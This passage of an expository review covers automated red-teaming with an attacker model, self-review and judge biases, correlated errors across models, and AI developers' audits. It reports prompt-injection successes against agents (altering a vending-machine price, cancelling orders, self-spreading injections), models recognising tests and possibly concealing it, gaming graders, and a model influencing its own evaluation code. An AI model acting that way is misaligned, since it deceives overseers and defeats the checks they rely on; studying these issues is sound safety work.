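3. Automatic checks reject a final version that breaks the rules of the exercise.
4. The defender carries out the task with the final version in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful outcome occurs, the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its task, and both learn from the result.

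GPT-Red uses trial runs instead of a diagnosis. It sometimes has access to everything the defender did, and often to the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. It can therefore learn from the defender's behaviour without the defender's cooperation, much as the attacker in Go used KataGo's predicted moves but not its evaluation.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders reduced this, because an attack that beats one defender may fail against another. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed against the other defenders, so the attacker had adapted to individual defenders.

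The comparison with people used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human testers had attacked AI agents, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-Red* (2026). Some of this gap comes from the chance to practise. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack, and better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red's training also explains part of the gap, because on ten other tasks GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones.

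GPT-Red's attacks also worked on models outside its training. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the training run against earlier GPT models, and the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against some of the older ones. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which included changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. The paper does not name the model behind the vending machine. The other targets in these tests were OpenAI's own models, so success against them is weaker evidence about models with different training.

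OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition, but people had written those for older models. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task left out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. No model can reach 100% on these tests because some of the labels are wrong.

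The sub-4% figure has the same weakness as KataGo's wins over the attackers it had trained against, since KataGo still lost to an attacker trained separately. GPT-Red helped choose the training cases and then chose the test cases, so any failure it doesn't find would be missing from both. A stronger test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, preferably starting from a different model.

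The training scenarios also limit GPT-Red. They specify the harmful goal and where it may write, and the rules exclude changes that its designers consider unrealistic. It has had less training on images, long conversations and requests for prohibited content. Wallace and colleagues add that their comparison does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it has missed.

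A later finding suggests that these limits are not absolute. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found attacks that could spread between simulated agents (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). A trained attacker can evidently find unfamiliar kinds of failure, but this one could appear only because the simulated agents could write emails and files that other agents might read.

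### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded for each success has little incentive to vary its attacks. Suppose one strategy works 80% of the time and another, which exploits a different flaw, works 60% of the time. The attacker earns the most reward by always using the first, so its record will contain only one of the two flaws, though a tester would want to know about both.

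Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this narrowing when they trained an attacker and a defender against each other. Two methods that encourage variety in individual word choices did not solve the problem, because the attacker can word the same strategy in many ways. The trained defender did well on some standard tests but stayed weaker against unfamiliar attacks. The attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on another made up of attacks unlike those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or using a varied pool of defenders.

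Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect in three further training runs. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar meanings lay close together. For each harmful goal *b*, let *d_b* be the average distance between the attacks written for that goal. The share of variety that remains after training is

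(sum of d_b after training)/(sum of d_b before training).

After 12 rounds, this share was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the success rate of the first attempt at each goal rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three training updates to 63% in the last three. Anyone who followed only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

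In two of the runs, variety rose above its starting level before falling. In one, several families still accounted for substantial shares of the successes at the end. The attacks had also become longer, which affects the distances. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining share was about 0.7, though still below 1 in every run.

Tava decided when to stop after looking at the results, so the reported certainty is somewhat overstated. Tava also did not test an attacker trained against a fixed defender, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from training the two together. Even so, the results agree with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, and the repeated word that Perez and colleagues found is an earlier example from a different training method.

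GPT-Red's varied defenders are a sensible remedy, because they penalize the attacker for relying on one strategy. But they encourage variety only where they differ from one another. If two strategies work equally well against all of them, the attacker can still use one and ignore the other. A direct reward for variety could help. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found that such a reward sometimes improved both success and variety, but sometimes made training collapse.

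### Failures that nobody put on the list

Even an attacker that produces varied attacks needs to know what to look for. Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one set of harmful goals and tested it on both those goals and new ones. Training raised its success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the goals it was trained on, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on the new ones. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals.

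Some of this difference comes from how success was judged. A language model judged the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs judged the unseen ones. For a few unseen goals, the preparation step had also changed the goal so much that no attacker could satisfy the detector. The gains on unseen goals are real but much smaller than the success rate on familiar goals would suggest, and somebody had already written down both the familiar and the unseen goals.

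Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated red-teaming is limited mainly by its *threat model*, the set of harms, methods of attack and circumstances that a test considers. Automation can search that set faster than people can, but a faster search does not reveal what the set leaves out. Gaikwad calls the difference between the situations in the threat model and those in actual use the *threat-model coverage gap*. He compares it with cryptography around 1990, when specialists concentrated on the mathematics of codes while almost all fraud at cash machines came from faulty equipment, poor installation and human procedures.

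He illustrates the gap with a small experiment on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In English, none of 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark produced an unsafe response. The same requests translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe responses in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. Software translated the requests and judged the responses, and no native speakers checked the results. The 375 attempts are the same 75 requests in five languages, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests would. By the 3/*n* rule, 75 safe responses in English are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

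The experiment supports the claim that an English test can miss failures in other languages, but it does not show that automation cannot find them. Once a person had decided to include the other languages, the whole test ran automatically on one laptop in about two hours. The experiment did not uncover a new category of harm, since the requests came from an existing list. GPT-Red's discovery of attacks that spread between agents also counts against a strict version of the argument. Gaikwad says he would be refuted if an automated attacker with an English-centred list of harms found harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do. Neither his experiment nor the work on GPT-Red tests this.

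One objection is that developers will learn of missing harms from incidents after release and add them to the list. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Harms that English-language news rarely covers may therefore be missing from both the original tests and the later corrections.

There is a strong case for automating the search for a known type of failure. Automated methods can try hundreds of thousands of inputs, and in the competition scenarios they succeeded far more often than people did. Replacing human testers because of this result would be a mistake, since both sides were given the same scenarios and the comparison did not measure the ability to think of new ones. Gaikwad proposes separately measuring how efficiently a method finds failures within a stated threat model and how quickly testers add new types of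 harm to that model. He also wants each benchmark to list the languages, legal systems and uses it leaves out, so that people who know those settings can see where their help is needed. Once they have described a new type of harm, an automated attacker can search for examples of it.

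## Language models reviewing their own work

In Kang and colleagues' red-teaming experiments, a model was good at explaining why an attack on it had failed, but a simulated system determined whether the attack had worked. When a model reviews its own work, it also judges the result itself. For example, coding agents often review their own changes before a developer accepts them, and some agents judge whether an action is safe before taking it.

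Suppose a model has written the shipping program that wrongly charges for a 50-euro order, and then approves it in a review. Researchers have studied several causes of such approvals, and they are easy to confuse:

- *Self-attribution bias* is leniency towards work that appears in the conversation as the model's own.
- *Self-preference* is a tendency to favour text that the model wrote, perhaps because its style and wording are familiar.
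- A *repeated error* occurs when the model misreads "50 euros or more" in the review just as it did when writing the program. The model as writer and the model as reviewer then have a shared blind spot.

In a fresh session, the model receives the program without the conversation that produced it. This removes self-attribution bias, but self-preference and repeated errors remain because the text and the model are the same.

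### Leniency towards the model's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten language models judged an action differently depending on where it appeared in a conversation. In the baseline, the action was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other formats, the action was in the model's own reply, and the model rated it in that reply or the next one.

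In one test, the models rated the correctness of patches, which are small changes to a program, for real software problems. The software's own tests determined whether each patch worked. Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0.5 for guessing.

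The reviewer ranked a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100 in the baseline (AUROC 0.99), 8 in 100 when the model rated its patch in the next reply (0.92), and 11 in 100 when it did so in the same reply (0.89). Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

The size of this drop is uncertain because Khullar and colleagues describe the 0.99 figure inconsistently. In one place they say it comes from ratings in a new conversation, and in another from Claude Sonnet 4 rating patches by GPT-5. If the second description is right, the change of reviewer may explain part of the drop.

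However, their other experiments also found the bias. In one, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes the same bias and reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters forced them to click it.

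When the patch stayed in the user's message, telling the model that it or another model had written the patch typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Removing the author's name is therefore a poor substitute for starting a new conversation.

The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when the experimenters put another model's patch into the reviewer's turn. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can therefore miss the bias. In the patch experiment, for example, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 for work the reviewer had not written. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

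### The self-correction blind spot

A related experiment tests whether models correct mistakes while they are still working on an answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's unfinished reply. The model then continued, and Tsui checked whether it reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply)/(success rate with the error in the user's message).

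Fourteen open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. A model has a blind spot of that size if, for example, it corrects 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21.3% of the same errors in its own reply. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions and flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors in the user's message.

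Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most of the example answers in the ordinary training sets he examined lack words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had little or no blind spot. But in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. These results are compatible because a model may correct more mistakes while working and still rate the finished work too leniently.

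The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted, so it doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. He also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Moving these into the user's message, where they no longer appeared as the models' own, helped the models catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

### Preference for familiar text

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, because a strong model often gives the better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own bad answers with how often it votes for equally bad answers from a similarly able model. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one on 40% of difficult questions, and prefers the other model's wrong answer on 35%, only the extra five percentage points count as self-preference.

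Studies disagree about how much self-preference remains after such corrections. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding the names is not an effective safeguard.

The usual explanation for self-preference is familiarity. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this explanation by comparing answers with similarly low perplexity. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, judges scored 1.48 for programming answers and 1.03 for health answers, so low perplexity does not fully explain the preference in programming. The score rose to 1.88 for programming answers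 that the judge recognised as its own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind judging after accounting for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge. But its judges evaluated selections they had made, which contained no trace of their writing style, so the result provides little evidence about whether judges favour a familiar style.

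The same study found that labels naming the author changed the scores, whereas Khullar and colleagues found little effect. The two studies used different tasks, and neither shows which result is more typical. Removing the labels takes almost no effort, but it leaves the style of the text unchanged, as does starting a fresh session.

### Errors that the model would make again

The clearest evidence that a model's blind spots persist when it reviews its own answers comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions from five collections. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

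To test whether this was only because the models approve almost anything, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, again in fresh sessions and without being told which model had written each one. Their analysis accounted for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was the reviewer's own.

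Odds are the probability of accepting an answer divided by the probability of rejecting it. If a model accepts 60% of another model's errors, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.32 gives odds of 3.48, so the model accepts about 78% of comparable errors of its own. Multiplying 1.5 by 8.53 instead raises the share to about 93%.

Self-attribution bias cannot explain this, because the answers came from outside the conversation. A preference for familiar wording might explain some of it, but the models also repeated their mistakes. When they answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they gave the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

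Asking a model the same question several times often does not expose such mistakes either, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these *self-consistent errors*. A method that treats disagreement among a model's answers as a warning will miss them.

Using the reviews as feedback did not help much. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the collection, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, with the reviewer's approval. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

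Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then turned the difference between the two answers into a specific question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and the result determined whether the first answer was kept. In a preliminary test, this method rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. It applied only when the two answers differed, so it could not catch an error the model repeated exactly.

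The final version reduced wrong approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best other method that hid the first answer. These results may not apply to larger models or other subjects. In a comparison of five models, wrong approvals were 22 to 34 points more common on medical questions than on general ones.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in general knowledge. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Discarding the rejected answers would still reduce the share of wrong answers from 24.5% to about 18%. Gemma was better at recognising plausible wrong answers that were not its own.

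A model may also miss its own errors because they are hard for any reviewer to find. In Pandit, Xu and colleagues' *Hard2Verify* (2025), human experts checked 1,860 steps in mathematical solutions by three leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to find, so this is weak evidence of a blind spot specific to Gemini. Jin and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because it accounts for how convincing each author's errors are.

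Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, the models judged their own steps more accurately than they had solved them. Checking a solution can therefore be easier than producing it, even for the model that wrote it.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the reviewer should help with repeated errors, but only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of how similar two models' errors are. They call it *CAPA*, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

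CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each draws an answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the level expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and each question has *k* options, chance agreement is

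a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and put all their probability on one option each time. Their chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, where the first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. If they give the same answer to 76% of the questions, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

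Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a capable judge should resemble an accurate model. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

For example, one of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore does not make the ranking neutral. Goel and colleagues did not experimentally vary how similar the models were, so they cannot prove that similarity caused the higher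 scores.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors more directly by looking at the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

| Public leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The random figures are a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a reviewer that would choose the same wrong option will still approve it.

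Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they controlled for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, stronger reviewers will miss fewer errors, but other strong models may also miss a larger share of those errors.

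Models with different names can make the same errors. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These shared errors also affect model rankings. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks an answer as correct if it matches the judge's own. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

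Majority voting does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

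### A second review by another model

Models from different families tend to make less similar errors, but pairing them may not greatly reduce the number of errors both miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to get verdicts from 15 open models on whether fixed claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

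How often two reviewers miss the same error depends on each reviewer's accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. About 9.8% of false claims then get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each reviewer so that it accepts only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%. A weak reviewer from another model family can therefore be a worse choice than a strong one from the same family.

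In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this with open-ended reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then added five errors to each in separate sessions. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the results. The table compares pairs of reviews, all done in fresh sessions without the original instructions.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
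|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on 29 of the 30 items | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more errors than two Claude reviews. It found only about four points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain over Claude may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing these items, and the experiment cannot separate that from the benefit of using a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored no better than Claude despite coming from another developer.

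A fresh session alone did not significantly improve Claude's reviews. Song scored them with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work. One possible reason for the small difference is that Claude had planted the errors in other sessions rather than making them while producing the work. The fresh session also lacked the original instructions, which makes the comparison less clear.

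The data have other weaknesses. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and 30 reviews that he could not confirm were unedited model output. He also could not check the remaining Claude reviews against the original output. Results varied considerably between runs, with the three sets of Claude reviews finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the available runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. The headline figures, 56.7% and 42.7%, are the highest in each range, although every mixed pair did better than every Claude pair.

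The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. Only about 30% of each reviewer's findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real flaws, but adding a second reviewer also gives a developer more false alarms to check.

Claude reviewed code better than the other models did, and they reviewed tutorials better. This gives some support for mixing reviewers, but 30 items from one author are too few to establish a general rule.

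### Estimating how many flaws both reviewers missed

Developers reviewing real work can use *capture-recapture*, a method for counting animals, to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

Suppose two reviewers each find 40 real flaws in a program, and 20 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first had found. If the reviewers' findings are independent, the second reviewer probably found half of all the flaws, so the total is about

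40 × 40/20 = 80.

Together the reviewers found 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 20 undiscovered.

Now suppose the program contains another 40 flaws that neither reviewer can recognise. The true total is 120, but the reviewers' reports are the same, so the estimate is still 80. The developers believe 20 flaws remain when there are really 60.

The estimate can also be too low when the reviewers merely find some flaws harder than others. On average, it is roughly

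true total × P(A finds) × P(B finds)/P(both find).

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, when some flaws are harder to find than others, the probability that both reviewers find a flaw is larger than the product of their separate probabilities, so the estimate falls below the true total. In the example, each reviewer finds 40 of the 120 flaws, with 20 found by both, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. If the reviewers tend to find different flaws, as the code readers and testers did in one of the railway programs, the estimate is too high.

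Song's counts show how far capture-recapture can underestimate the number of errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. Capture-recapture therefore estimates a total of 56 × 64/35, or about 102. The two reviewers had found 85 different errors between them, so a developer would expect about 17 more. There were 65 more, nearly four times as many, even though the reviewers came from different companies.

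Planting known flaws, as Song did, directly shows how many the reviewers miss. The result applies to real flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. If the model under review writes the planted flaws, it may leave out the kinds it cannot recognise, and the measured miss rate will be too low.

For simple factual claims, developers can count some shared errors without planting anything or knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, so the rate of shared errors is at least the share of pairs where this happens.

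This minimum can also be far below the true rate. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The test counts those 6 shared errors because both models contradict themselves. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the test does not count the shared error. Training a model to answer more consistently would remove contradictions without necessarily making its answers more accurate, and the test would then find fewer of the shared errors.

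## AI developers auditing new models with related models

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has to find out how the model behaves in far more situations than people could test by hand. Developers therefore use other models to question the new one and judge its answers. These auditing models usually come from the same company, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more of their errors than models from different companies do.

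Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its audits in *system cards*, long reports it publishes with new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May, shows which models did which jobs in the audit.

### Who asks the questions and who scores the answers

The broadest test is the *automated behavioural audit*. It starts from about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to act against its users, and ordinary requests. Each session then has three steps:

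1. An *investigator* model receives a scenario and plays everyone except the model under test. It writes the user's messages and invents the results of the tools that the model tries to use.
2. The investigator can rewind the conversation, start again, or insert text as if the model under test had written it. One session can contain dozens of conversations.
3. A *judge* model reads the session and scores it on several dozen measures, such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse.

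Two investigators worked through the whole list, producing about 2,600 sessions. In some of them, Opus 4.8 used real software on isolated computers, and some continued real work sessions in which earlier models had behaved recklessly.

| Job in the assessment of Opus 4.8 | Model |
|---|---|
| Question the model in simulated sessions | Claude Mythos Preview, and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards |
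| Score those sessions | The same two models, according to the captions of the charts |
| Summarise training transcripts and flag surprising behaviour | Opus 4.7 |
| Score how well the model follows Anthropic's written principles | Opus 4.7 |
| Estimate how realistic the test sessions look | Opus 4.8 itself |
| Compare the draft report with staff discussions | Mythos Preview |

Anthropic used the version without safeguards because it expected that version to be especially good at provoking misuse. This avoids the refusals that Kang and colleagues often encountered when they asked models to write attacks for red-teaming.

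Opus 4.8 only read transcripts and estimated whether each came from a test or from real use; it did not choose the questions or score the answers. It easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work. Anthropic calls the first result concerning, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The second result is more encouraging but is weaker evidence, because those sessions consisted almost entirely of real text. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately giving wrong estimates.

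Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers then read a selection of the summaries and transcripts. They found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy whatever was grading it, in ways that departed from the task. The summaries may omit behaviour that Opus 4.7 treats as unremarkable, and researchers would then find that behaviour only if they happened to open the right transcripts.

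When Mythos Preview reviewed the draft, it could compare the text with internal staff discussions. It described the draft as broadly accurate but pointed out, among other things, that there was no specific test for a model that games its own training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. This kind of review can reveal that a company has left out something its staff know, but is much less likely to reveal a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed.

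Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the same pattern a generation later. This time Opus 4.8 rated training transcripts, looking for those in which the new model reasoned about a grader, and Mythos 5 reviewed the draft. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has sections on an automated audit and on British government testing, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

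### Behaviour too rare for the audit

Mythos 5 objected that the draft's list of blind spots left out some that Anthropic's staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of sessions could measure them well.

The arithmetic supports this. If a behaviour appears in one session in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,600 sessions is

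1 − 0.9999^2,600 ≈ 23%.

If the audit finds no examples, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.12%, which is more than one session in 1,000. The investigators raise the chance of finding bad behaviour by creating situations in which it is likely, but only for the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to include. Even when a session contains the behaviour, the audit detects it only if the judge recognises it.

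Coverage can also be thin for whole types of work, such as the multi-agent and very long-running tasks mentioned in the September card. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model so far. The audit had about 2,000 scenarios by then, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

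### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software

A model can also influence its assessment by working on the software that runs the tests. Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

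Anthropic nevertheless considered the risk from Opus 4.6 small, because the model scored low on tests of its ability to sabotage work and staff had seen no sign of hidden aims in extensive daily use. The second reason is more independent, since the test scores come from evaluation software and are good evidence only if the model had not affected the software that produced them.

A model can distort a result without bad intentions. Suppose a programmer asks the model to fix a test program that stops whenever the model takes too long, and the model does this by counting unfinished runs as passes. The programmer sees the test run to the end, but if the model often gets stuck on the hardest cases, the test now counts its worst failures as passes.

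People make such mistakes too. The September card contains a correction from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist attacks. In earlier cards, runs of some Claude models labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Developers can guard against such errors by running the repaired software on older models whose results they already know, or by having someone other than the model under test review the changes.

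### What agreement within one family can show

Anthropic reports that its two investigators generally agreed about Opus 4.8. Replacing one with the other would never have turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. The comparisons are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of a single investigator.

Agreement between the two investigators shows that the measurement is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are right. Two thermometers from a factory that set its scale two degrees too high will agree with each other, and both will be wrong. Both investigators were Claude models, so they may have learned similar ideas about which behaviour is acceptable, and Opus 4.8 may have learned the same ideas. Showing that the scores are right requires comparing them with a standard from outside the Claude family.

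Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the alignment assessment to support one of the claims in the company's argument that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive flaws that nobody has found.

Anthropic tests for one kind of family bias by having a model grade transcripts with and without a statement that Claude wrote them, then comparing the scores. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's. The difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between those two models and Haiku.

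Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient when told that Claude was the author, the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this. The wording implies that Opus 4.7, which did much of the grading for Opus 4.8, was lenient in the same way. General leniency towards Claude would not distort comparisons between Claude models much, because it would raise all their scores. It matters more for comparisons with other companies' models and for claims about how well a model behaves in absolute terms.

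The label test cannot detect an error that the judge makes regardless of the label. Write the judge's score for a transcript as

q + ℓ + s,

where *q* is the score that a perfect judge would give, *ℓ* is the effect of the label, and *s* is the judge's remaining error. Without the label the score is q + s. The difference between the two is ℓ, so *s* drops out of the test whatever its size.

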